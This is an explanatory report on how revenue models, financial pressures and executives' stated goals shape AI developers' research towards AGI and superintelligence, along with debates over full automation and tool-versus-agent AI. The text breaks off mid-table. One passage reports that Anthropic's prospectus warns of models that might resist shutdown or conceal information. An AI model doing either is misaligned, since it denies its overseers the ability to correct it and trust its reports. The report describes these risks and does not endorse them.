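# How commercial incentives to replicate or surpass human cognition shape AI research goals

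## What AI developers sell and how they choose research goals

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence researchers have tried to imitate the human mind and have measured their programs against it. For decades, universities, governments and a few corporate laboratories funded most of the work, and the resulting programs seldom had many paying customers. The most capable systems now come from companies that sell them. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, depend on revenue from those models and on money from investors who expect future earnings. Google, Meta and SpaceX (the owner of Elon Musk's xAI) train comparable models as part of larger businesses. In this report, a developer is a company of either kind that trains its own large AI models, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.

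Several developers say they aim to match or exceed human ability. People disagree about how much the prospect of revenue explains that goal, partly because the goal has more than one meaning.

### Four things "replicating or expanding human cognition" can mean

AI models can do some of the work that companies pay people to do. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume jobs such as invoice processing and data entry, at half the price of two others in its range, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A model can do a clerk's work if it is cheap and right often enough, even if it isn't sociable or better than the best clerk.

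Some AI products are made to behave like a person in conversation. Replika, a companion app launched in 2017, gives users a simulated friend to chat with. Some users have grown deeply attached to it, although it doesn't do office work or have special expertise.

AI can surpass every person at a task without being able to replace many workers. Stockfish, a free chess program, beats the strongest grandmasters, but it cannot hold a conversation, and very few employers hire chess players. Stockfish is superior only at chess, whereas superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans across most cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard that requires AI to match people across most cognitive work, though each developer has its own definition.

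Lastly, a machine may extend a person's own abilities. With a spreadsheet, a shop owner can try out fifty different prices in an afternoon and see what each does to the year's profit, which hardly anyone would attempt on paper. The owner still decides. (Spreadsheets also took over arithmetic that clerks once did for wages, so the example is not perfectly clean. Few are.)

Economists distinguish automation, in which a machine does a task in place of a person, from augmentation, in which a machine enables a person to do more or to do something new. The terms describe how a product is used more than the product itself. For example, PYMNTS reports that OpenAI sells investment banks a version of ChatGPT for drafting financial models, research notes and client presentations. A bank could use the same software to augment its analysts, so that they cover twice as many companies, or to automate half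 of their work, so that it covers the same companies with half the analysts. OpenAI might charge the same amount in either case.

Many arguments about AI companies shift between different meanings of "replicate or surpass human cognition". Firms' willingness to pay for automated bookkeeping is not evidence that they want a machine with a personality, and a record score in mathematics does not show that a developer is selling a system that can replace a worker.

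### Where the revenue comes from

The most familiar source of revenue is the subscription, a fixed monthly fee for a chatbot. About 100 million customers pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of the people who use it in a given week. The rest pay nothing but still use computing power. Anthropic also sells subscriptions, under names such as Pro and Max.

Businesses mostly pay for AI models by usage, measured in tokens, the small units in which a model reads and writes. Anthropic calls this its "pay-for-intelligence" model and expects usage fees to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

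Agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and its Claude Cowork does office tasks; customers pay for them by subscription or by usage. Agents matter to revenue because an agent that works for an hour uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering one question. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work.

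Some AI developers also earn money from advertising or from licensing their models for resale. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called the idea "unsettling". *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the company put its advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year. Anthropic has no advertising business, but it lets Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell its models to their cloud customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) describes this arrangement and the enormous computing bills Anthropic owes the same three companies.

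Anthropic gets most of its revenue from large business customers. Those spending at least $100,000 a year accounted for 74% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026), and five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue over the first nine months. OpenAI grew as a consumer company but has also shifted toward business customers, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that they now supply more than half of its revenue. Google and Meta can fund AI research from advertising businesses that long predate their chatbots.

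A developer that charges by the token earns more when its models can take on longer and harder jobs. One that sells advertising earns more when people keep talking to its chatbot, whether or not it does any work for them.

### Revenue, losses and the stock market

The two companies' figures are not equally reliable. Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. A prospectus must contain audited annual accounts, so Anthropic's 2025 figures are audited, but its 2026 figures are not, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. OpenAI has published no prospectus. Its 2025 figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Zitron (2026) obtained and described in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly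 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*; he says the Financial Times verified them. Its figures for the third quarter of 2026 come only from results it gave its investors, in documents that the Wall Street Journal saw and Jin reported on in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
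| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59bn | $8.06bn | $41.9bn | Prospectus, audited |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.24bn | $1.26bn | $104bn | Amended prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 | $16.96bn | $0.57bn | $23.29bn | Amended prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07bn | $20.92bn | about $38.5bn | Audited accounts, obtained by the press |
| OpenAI, July–September 2026 | $10bn | $10.9bn (adjusted) | not public | Company statement to investors, seen by the press |

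Anthropic's net loss is far larger than its operating loss because of an accounting rule. The company raised much of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion on such terms and the company then doubles in value, the shares the investor could claim are worth about $2 billion. The company must record the extra $1 billion as a loss because it owes more on paper, even though it has paid out no money. Of the $80.7 billion that Anthropic lost in the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from revaluing these notes and similar instruments. The charge was $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025, rising as investors valued the company more highly.

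OpenAI's 2025 loss also includes a large item, a charge of roughly $30 billion on rights that its investors held before it became a for-profit corporation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO* (2026) attributes this information to an unnamed source of the Financial Times. For both companies, the operating loss better shows whether revenue from customers covers the cost of the business.

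On that measure Anthropic is close to breaking even, and OpenAI is far from it. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 but returned to a loss in the third, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss excludes pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to unnamed sources in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's operating loss includes such pay, so headlines that compare the two numbers understate OpenAI's loss relative to Anthropic's.

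Annualised revenue, which projects a recent pace of sales over a year, needs even more caution. Anthropic, for instance, multiplies its last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). In October an unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI had reached $50 billion on its own version of this measure. According to Landymore, that was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month earlier. Actual revenue of $10 billion a quarter is more consistent with the lower figure.

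Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The sale raised $81.3 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private placement to companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June and now aims to list in 2027.

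### How a research goal gets set

Developers do not publish minutes of the meetings where they choose what to work on, but projects usually proceed as follows. Researchers have an idea, such as a way to keep a model on the same task for several days, and try it on a small model. If it works, they ask for more computing power, more colleagues and a place in the next release, and someone with a budget has to approve each request. Commercial considerations can influence this process at five points.

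Computing power is an AI developer's scarcest resource. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on it in 2025, more than half its operating expenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. OpenAI's research and development cost $19.18 billion that year, more than its entire revenue. Much of the same hardware can either train new models or serve paying customers, so a large experiment displaces other experiments, sales, or both. Executives therefore have to choose among training runs, and expected revenue is an obvious way to rank them. Security can also affect the decision. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

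Hiring shapes research goals more slowly. A company that recruits fifty specialists in software agents will have fifty people proposing projects on software agents the following year. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it would reinvest revenue in research, talent and computing infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge* (2026). This explicitly links sales to staffing but doesn't specify which kinds of staff the money would fund.

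Commercial incentives may shape research goals least visibly through the choice of tests. Researchers need a score to judge whether a new model is better than the last, and they tend to improve whatever the score measures. In reinforcement learning the connection is direct, because developers train the model by rewarding outputs that score well. They do this in training environments, which are simulated tasks scored automatically or by experts. Coding is lucrative to sell and also easy to score, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. A developer that builds its environments from the work its customers pay for trains the model toward what those customers want, even if no executive has announced a change of goal.

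Release deadlines favour research that can ship soon over projects that might take years to produce results. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to a source in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A company whose sales jump with each new model has good reason to release before its rivals. Deadlines can still slip, as when OpenAI held back a model in the autumn of 2026 after it did poorly in safety evaluations.

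A company seeking investment also has to say how large it could become. It often does this by naming an addressable market, which is the yearly revenue it would have if it captured all the demand it says it could serve. This figure is not a forecast. Anthropic did not name an addressable market, but it estimated that knowledge workers worldwide created more than $40 trillion in value in 2025, and Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* treats that figure as effectively the same thing. Executives who have presented all the world's office work to shareholders as a potential market will find it awkward to explain a research programme that leads to something much smaller.

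It is debatable how tightly such promises bind. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote in a new research plan. But the company has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The rest must come from customers or investors, so the founders still depend on them despite holding a majority of the votes.

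Through all five channels, research goals can also influence revenue. Anthropic concentrated early on training its models to write code, and CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) credits that focus with attracting its business customers, which suggests that the research goal came first and the money followed. OpenAI's year looks more like the reverse, since it shut down its video model, Sora, at around the time its leaders turned towards products for developers and businesses, where a rival was making a great deal of money. Neither case is decisive. Anthropic may have picked coding because it could see who would pay, and OpenAI may regard business revenue as necessary for reaching a goal it has held all along. As long as the most ambitious research also sells best, developers would behave the same way whether they chose their goals for the money or earned the money because of their goals. Useful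 evidence has to come from cases where a developer had to choose between ambition and sales.

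## What the leading developers say they are trying to build

When executives at the major AI developers write about superintelligence, as they often do, they may be stating that their company intends to build it, predicting that someone will, or warning of what could follow. Only statements of intent directly support the common claim that these developers publicly aim at superhuman intelligence. When Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could threaten human existence, for example, it is warning of a risk rather than announcing a product. The companies also use the same terms for quite different systems, so their definitions matter as much as their promises.

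Official statements show what a company wants customers, recruits and shareholders to think it is doing. How it spends its money is another matter.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", which doesn't by itself require the company to build AGI. Its Charter, a short statement of principles from 2018, says OpenAI will try to build safe AGI directly, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. The Charter also promises that if a safety-minded rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it instead.

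OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A chatbot that needs a person to steer it at every step is not highly autonomous. Because AGI must outperform humans rather than match them, it is already somewhat superhuman under this definition. Economically valuable work is work that someone would pay for, but OpenAI does not explain how to count "most" of it. A system that ran entirely on servers could do an accountant's job but could not fit a boiler, so whether it qualified would depend on whether physical labour counts and whether "most" is measured in tasks, jobs or wages.

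OpenAI has also used a looser definition, which does not mention work. Its older page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and VentureBeat (2025) was still quoting that version in January 2025.

That month Altman announced a further goal. In *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog dated 5 January, he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense, and continued, "We are beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence". A few weeks earlier, according to Time, he had guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expect and "matter much less", with a long stretch of progress between it and superintelligence. AGI as the Charter defines it, machines that outperform people at most paid work, would surely matter a great deal. Altman therefore seems to have meant something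 weaker by AGI, and to have been using "superintelligence" for the more ambitious goal.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman called OpenAI "before anything else" a superintelligence research company. He suggested first solving alignment (getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want over the long term), then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (December 2025), he wrote that the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence" within another decade. This prediction comes close to a plan because it is about his own company, but Altman could be wrong about the odds without having changed his aim.

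OpenAI's language became more restrained in 2026. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) uses the term superintelligence once, to warn of a future in which a handful of companies control it. His stated goal is to give "truly general AI" to as many people as possible. He does not define AGI or repeat the promise to stop competing with a rival that is ahead. Instead, he writes that OpenAI may at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects before going further. The German technology site heise online compared the principles with the Charter in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) and described a company less concerned with future AGI and more concerned with present questions of power.

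Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Their plan does not contain the word "superintelligence". They also reject automating everything, which they think would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

OpenAI still aims to go beyond human-level AI. Its automated researcher is meant to speed up the development of better AI, and a company that only wanted to match people would have little need for one. Altman and Pachocki expect that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July 2026 Altman still described superintelligent AI as "hugely positive" for the world and said he was excited to get to work on it. OpenAI's vocabulary has changed more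 than its direction, perhaps because a plan for the general public has to be more reassuring than a blog post for engineers.

Altman and Pachocki's rejection of total automation doesn't contradict OpenAI's Charter either. They want people to decide what is worth doing, but they leave open how much of the work machines would do. If OpenAI still defines AGI as it did in 2018, a personal AGI would be better than its owner at most jobs.

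### Meta and Microsoft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up a unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs in the summer of 2025. His open letter on its purpose, *Personal Superintelligence*, followed on 30 July. He wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta's vision was to bring a personal version of it to everyone.

In the letter, Zuckerberg describes what superintelligence would do for its owner, such as help with goals, creative projects and friendships, and the devices it would run on, chiefly glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He never defines the term or says what level of ability Meta would have to reach to succeed.

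In the letter, Zuckerberg contrasts Meta with unnamed others in the industry who, he writes, want to direct superintelligence centrally towards "automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. The phrase recalls "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter, but the Charter does not propose central direction or a dole. Only weeks before the letter, Altman had written that superintelligence should not be too concentrated in any person, company or country. As an account of what OpenAI had published, Zuckerberg's description is a caricature. Since June 2026 the two companies' slogans have been hard to tell apart, with Meta promising everyone a personal superintelligence and OpenAI promising everyone a personal AGI.

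Zuckerberg's distinction is mainly about who directs the system, not what it can do. An assistant that can help anyone with any goal could help an employer cut payroll. The distinction also suits Meta, which earns its money from the time people spend connecting. Zuckerberg expects people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. A writer for Windows Central could not tell whether the letter reflected a personal decision by Zuckerberg or an effort to keep Meta relevant while it trailed Google and OpenAI.

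Microsoft came to the subject later because its agreement with OpenAI had limited what its own AI unit could do (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). On 6 November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs that unit, announced a superintelligence team that he would lead. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) writes that people often take AGI to be the point at which AI can match human performance at all tasks, and that superintelligence goes far beyond that performance.

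Having defined it, he declines to build it, at least in that form. The "humanist superintelligence" he proposes is a set of systems that tend to specialise in one domain and operate within limits, under human control. He explicitly does not want a system designed to beat all humans at all tasks. His leading example is medical diagnosis. By Microsoft's figures, its diagnostic system solved 85% of the case challenges in the New England Journal of Medicine, where human doctors reach about 20% at most. That is superhuman performance, if the figures hold up in a clinic, but only of the narrow kind that Stockfish has at chess. (Suleyman also promises an AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would have to know about more than medicine.)

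Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft is prepared to give up some capability for control. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". In his own essay, Suleyman writes that nobody he has met in any company or research field has a reassuring answer for how to keep a continually improving system safe. He also writes "it's the superintelligence we're going to build" and predicts that medical superintelligence will arrive within a few years, so quoting only one line of the essay can give a misleading impression of Microsoft's position.

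### Safe Superintelligence, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Safe Superintelligence states the aim more bluntly than any other developer. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. In their founding statement, they gave it "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and they have deliberately avoided selling anything else in the meantime.

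Chinese developers have stated similar aims. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's annual cloud computing conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only a beginning, and that the ultimate goal was an artificial superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people. Alibaba had large online shopping and cloud computing businesses long before it stated this goal, so it did not need the idea to attract its first investors. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, has a more modest goal. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's destination, and in its public profile the company writes of unravelling the "mystery" of AGI, much as a research institute might.

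### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and burdened with science-fiction associations. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he preferred "powerful AI", which he defined as, among other things, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Anthropic also used "powerful AI" in the confidential draft prospectus for its share sale. *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, a Reuters analysis of the draft published in The Straits Times, quotes the company's definition of the term as systems that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". Anthropic adds that such systems will work with other AI systems, control laboratory equipment and robots, and run for weeks with little or no human intervention.

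This describes superhuman AI by almost anyone's standard, though Anthropic avoids the word superintelligence. How Anthropic uses the description is less clear. The draft presents Powerful AI as a development that Anthropic expects and wants investors to be ready for. The purpose that binds the company is worded differently. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The cover of its public prospectus gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. "Advanced" doesn't specify a level of capability, so a company could fulfil that purpose with models no better than today's.

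The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in the 318-page document and noted Anthropic's admission that it cannot assure anyone it will achieve that purpose. In the short mission statement attached to its notice of the filing, Anthropic promises research and products "that put safety at the frontier", which again commits the company to being among the leaders without saying how far it means to go.

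Other parts of the prospectus read more like a plan. According to the Reuters analysis, Anthropic wrote that AI must become vastly more capable because only AI can deal with the dangers of AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the public version and concluded that the core of the business plan is to have AI systems improve their successors, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals if it does not manage this. If his summary of this long legal document is right, Anthropic intends to build systems well beyond human ability and explains that goal in terms of competition.

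Most of what the press quoted from Anthropic's draft prospectus is risk disclosure, which is not evidence of what the company is trying to build. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or conceal information. Risk factors fill nearly a third of the draft, more than twice the space given to describing the business. A company selling shares has to disclose the risks it knows of, and shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that was disclosed before they bought. The warnings may well be sincere, since Amodei was giving similar ones before he had any shares to sell to the public.

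Google DeepMind describes its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". That statement includes no level of ability either, although Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, has spoken of building AGI for most of his career. DeepMind's safety research is more specific. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how to prepare for AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper presents this as a scenario that developers must be ready for, so it is better evidence of what DeepMind expects than of what it has promised.

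Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023 with the goal of understanding "the true nature of the universe", which describes a use for AI more than the kind of AI the company wants to build. Musk has often predicted that AI will soon be smarter than any person, but these predictions cover his rivals' systems as well as his own. His personal views have unusual influence at xAI because he controls its owner, SpaceX. SpaceX went public in 2026 with a class of stock that has ten votes a share, which lets Musk decide matters that shareholders vote on, according to the cover of its prospectus.

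### The statements side by side

| Developer | Words | Document | Date | What the words state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Charter, OpenAI | 2018 | Definition of the AGI it intends to build |
| OpenAI | "We are beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence" | *Reflections*, Altman | January 2025 | Intention |
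| OpenAI | "almost certain to build superintelligence" | *Ten years*, OpenAI | December 2025 | Prediction |
| OpenAI | "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" | *Our principles*, Altman | April 2026 | Warning |
| OpenAI | "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" | *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki | June 2026 | Intention |
| Meta | "Meta's vision is to bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | Zuckerberg's letter, Meta | July 2025 | Intention |
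| Microsoft | "it's the superintelligence we're going to build" | *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman | November 2025 | Intention, for a limited kind |
| Safe Superintelligence | "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" | Founding statement | June 2024 | Intention |
| Alibaba | Superintelligence as the ultimate goal (paraphrase) | Eddie Wu's conference speech | September 2025 | Intention |
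| DeepSeek | AGI as the destination (paraphrase) | Liang Wenfeng's remarks | 2024 | Intention, for AGI only |
| Anthropic | "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" | Draft prospectus, in The Straits Times | Autumn 2026 | Prediction |
| Anthropic | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Prospectus, in Nolan | October 2026 | Warning |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" | Prospectus cover, Anthropic | October 2026 | Intention, with no level of ability |
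| Google DeepMind | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Mission statement | Undated | Intention, with no level of ability |
| xAI | "the true nature of the universe" | Launch statement | July 2023 | Intention, with no level of ability |

### How the definitions differ

Suppose an AI system could handle invoices, insurance claims and customer complaints without supervision, and more accurately than any clerk, but could not produce original ideas. It would go a long way towards meeting the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, because a large share of paid work doesn't require original ideas. It would fall far short of Anthropic's definition of Powerful AI, which requires outperforming the best experts in nearly every cognitive field.

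Suppose a system did better than the experts but cost $10,000 an hour to run. It would meet Anthropic's definition. Whether it met OpenAI's would depend on what "outperform" means, since an employer comparing the system with an accountant would consider price as well as the quality of the work. Expert performance and paid work are both measures of ability, but paid work also involves reliability and, arguably, price, so developers can make great progress on one measure and very little on the other.

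Scientific discovery is a stricter standard than either, because an expert can know a whole field without finding anything new. Amodei's comparison with Nobel Prize winners, OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher and xAI's interest in the universe all lean toward this standard. Discovery also requires experiments, and even a brilliant model has to wait for cells to grow, so Anthropic's mention of laboratory equipment and robots is more substantive than it looks.

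Meta judges superintelligence by how well it serves an individual. An assistant with no more expertise than a well-read friend could meet that standard if it remembered everything about its owner and was always available. Zuckerberg would presumably not call such an assistant superintelligence, but nothing in his letter rules it out.

These measures fit the companies' businesses fairly well. Meta, which sells to advertisers who want individuals' attention, measures AI by what it does for individuals. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses with expensive professional staff and measures AI against experts. OpenAI is an exception, because it chose economically valuable work as its measure in 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory and had no products to sell.

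### How far the claim holds

Some developers of large models do not claim to be pursuing AGI. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, said in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and compared talk about it to talk of creating God. Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere has said that his company makes useful software for businesses, and has kept his distance from the pursuit of AGI. Both companies are much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and a sceptic could reply that they are presenting a limit on their budgets as a choice. But both train their own large models, so it would be false to say that all AI developers claim to be pursuing AGI.

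The leading developers differ in what they say they are trying to build. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Safe Superintelligence have each said they intend to build what they call superintelligence, though Microsoft means something narrower by the term than the others appear to. Anthropic is working toward systems that would surpass top experts at nearly everything, but it presents that description as a forecast and states its formal purpose more vaguely. Google DeepMind and DeepSeek speak of AGI. Information about xAI's goals comes largely from Musk's statements.

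Several of the largest developers say they intend to build AI that surpasses people across most cognitive work, and most of the rest expect such AI and are working on systems that could lead to it. Nearly all of these statements are about what a system can accomplish. Imitating a human mind is not the goal in any of them, and a machine could meet every definition in the table without thinking, or seeming to think, as a person does.

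## The view that the market for paid work makes full substitutes the goal

Employers already pay people to do most of what developers want AI to do. Pay for work makes up roughly half of all income, and world output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The world's wage bill is therefore probably near $60 trillion. Businesses spend far less on software. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM* cites forecasts of $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion for the business software market in 2030.

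A developer that sells a tool competes for part of the customer's software budget, while one that sells finished work can compete for the payroll. On this view, the payroll is so much larger that competition pushes developers toward systems that can do whole jobs, whatever their founders wanted, because a company that sells only assistants leaves most of the money to a rival. Alex Brunicki, a venture capital investor, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish*, that if Claude writes code from start to finish, its market is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

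### Mechanize's case for full automation

The most complete defence of this view comes from people who hope to profit from it. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched a company called Mechanize in San Francisco in 2025. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit co-founded by Besiroglu that studies trends in AI. In a launch announcement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, they promised virtual work environments, benchmarks and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". Their customers would be developers who want to train models on realistic office work. The New York Times quoted Besiroglu as wanting full automation to happen "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). Fortune reported that the head of the campaign group PauseAI US called him a traitor for leaving Epoch to start Mechanize.

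Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that nobody really has a choice between building agents that automate jobs and building tools that assist workers. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones, so technologies arrive in a more or less fixed order, soon after they become possible.
2. A society can give up a technology that has good substitutes, but it cannot give up one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.
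3. Machines could in principle do any task, so AI offers such an advantage almost everywhere, and a country that refuses it will fall far behind.
4. A system that needs no human is worth more than a tool, because the person holding a tool limits how much it can produce.
5. Someone will therefore build full substitutes for human labour, and the rest of us can only hasten this or wait for it.

Barnett and his co-founders argue that inventions arrive in a fixed order, and they list several that two people made independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and his co-founders also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI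 trained GPT-4 in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that if one inventor had not produced something, another would have, but weaker evidence about what people then do with it. The essay lists the wheel as something separate civilisations invented independently, but the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures and never built carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them.

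The founders base their claim about giving technologies up on a contrast between nuclear power, which countries could abandon because they had coal and gas, and nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to stop them. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but answer that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation's restraint proves little. That is a fair answer, but it leaves few clear ways to test the rule, because people tend to call an advantage overwhelming only after nobody has managed to forgo it.

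The step that matters most for commercial incentives is the comparison between substitutes and tools, and the founders explain it with the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner helps the cleaner, but somebody still has to be in the room. A robot that cleans unaided removes that limit, and a manufacturer could build a thousand of them to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues concede that in the short run AI will augment workers, because its abilities are limited. Their prediction is about the long run, so they could accept that most customers today want help and still expect those customers to want replacements later. (By Mowshowitz's account, they also think AGI is relatively far off.)

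They also welcome full automation, which they think would bring material abundance and medical cures that extend billions of lives. They expect these benefits to far exceed the costs. Some economists, however, think the incentive to replace people is already stronger than is good for society. Whether full automation is desirable is a separate question from whether the market will produce it.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago rejects the idea that nobody can alter the course of technology. He argues that people can speed up some technologies relative to others. If he is right, the order in which technologies arrive could matter a good deal, because tools that help workers might become established long before anything could replace those workers. Drago co-founded an AI start-up, Workshop Labs, and the Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers,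 so neither side is disinterested.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on technology, reached a similar conclusion from a debate about safety. Some people had proposed making AI safe by limiting it to providing information, such as classifications and predictions, while humans approved and carried out every action. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern predicted that these restricted systems would lose out to agents because they would be less efficient, less economically valuable and less intelligent.

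The point about efficiency is much the same as the one about the cleaning robot. The point about intelligence rests instead on Gwern's view that every problem is fundamentally a reinforcement-learning problem, which a system solves by trying things and learning from the results. A system that only gives advice has to learn from whatever data people give it.

Large language models complicate this prediction. They learned most of what they know by predicting human-written text, and they became impressive well before they could do anything except reply. But developers then gave them tools and trained them further with reinforcement learning, and products such as Claude Code now bring in a great deal of money. Customers can prefer agents even if the intelligence first came from predicting text.

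Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, describe the same commercial pressure. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that developers are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. They disagree with the founders of Mechanize about almost everything that would follow, so their agreement on this point makes it somewhat more credible.

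An agent that works alone for an hour and then hands its results to a person for approval is still an assistant, not a substitute for a worker. Whether it replaces the person depends largely on whether the buyer can do without the approval.

### What it costs to keep a person checking

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a task costs $50 when an employee does it by hand. An AI system can attempt it for $2, and an employee then spends $8 worth of time checking the result. The check catches every failure, and the employee redoes each failed task for $50. The average cost per task is $2 + $8 + ($50 × the failure rate).

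| Success rate | AI run | Human check | Redoing failures | Average cost |
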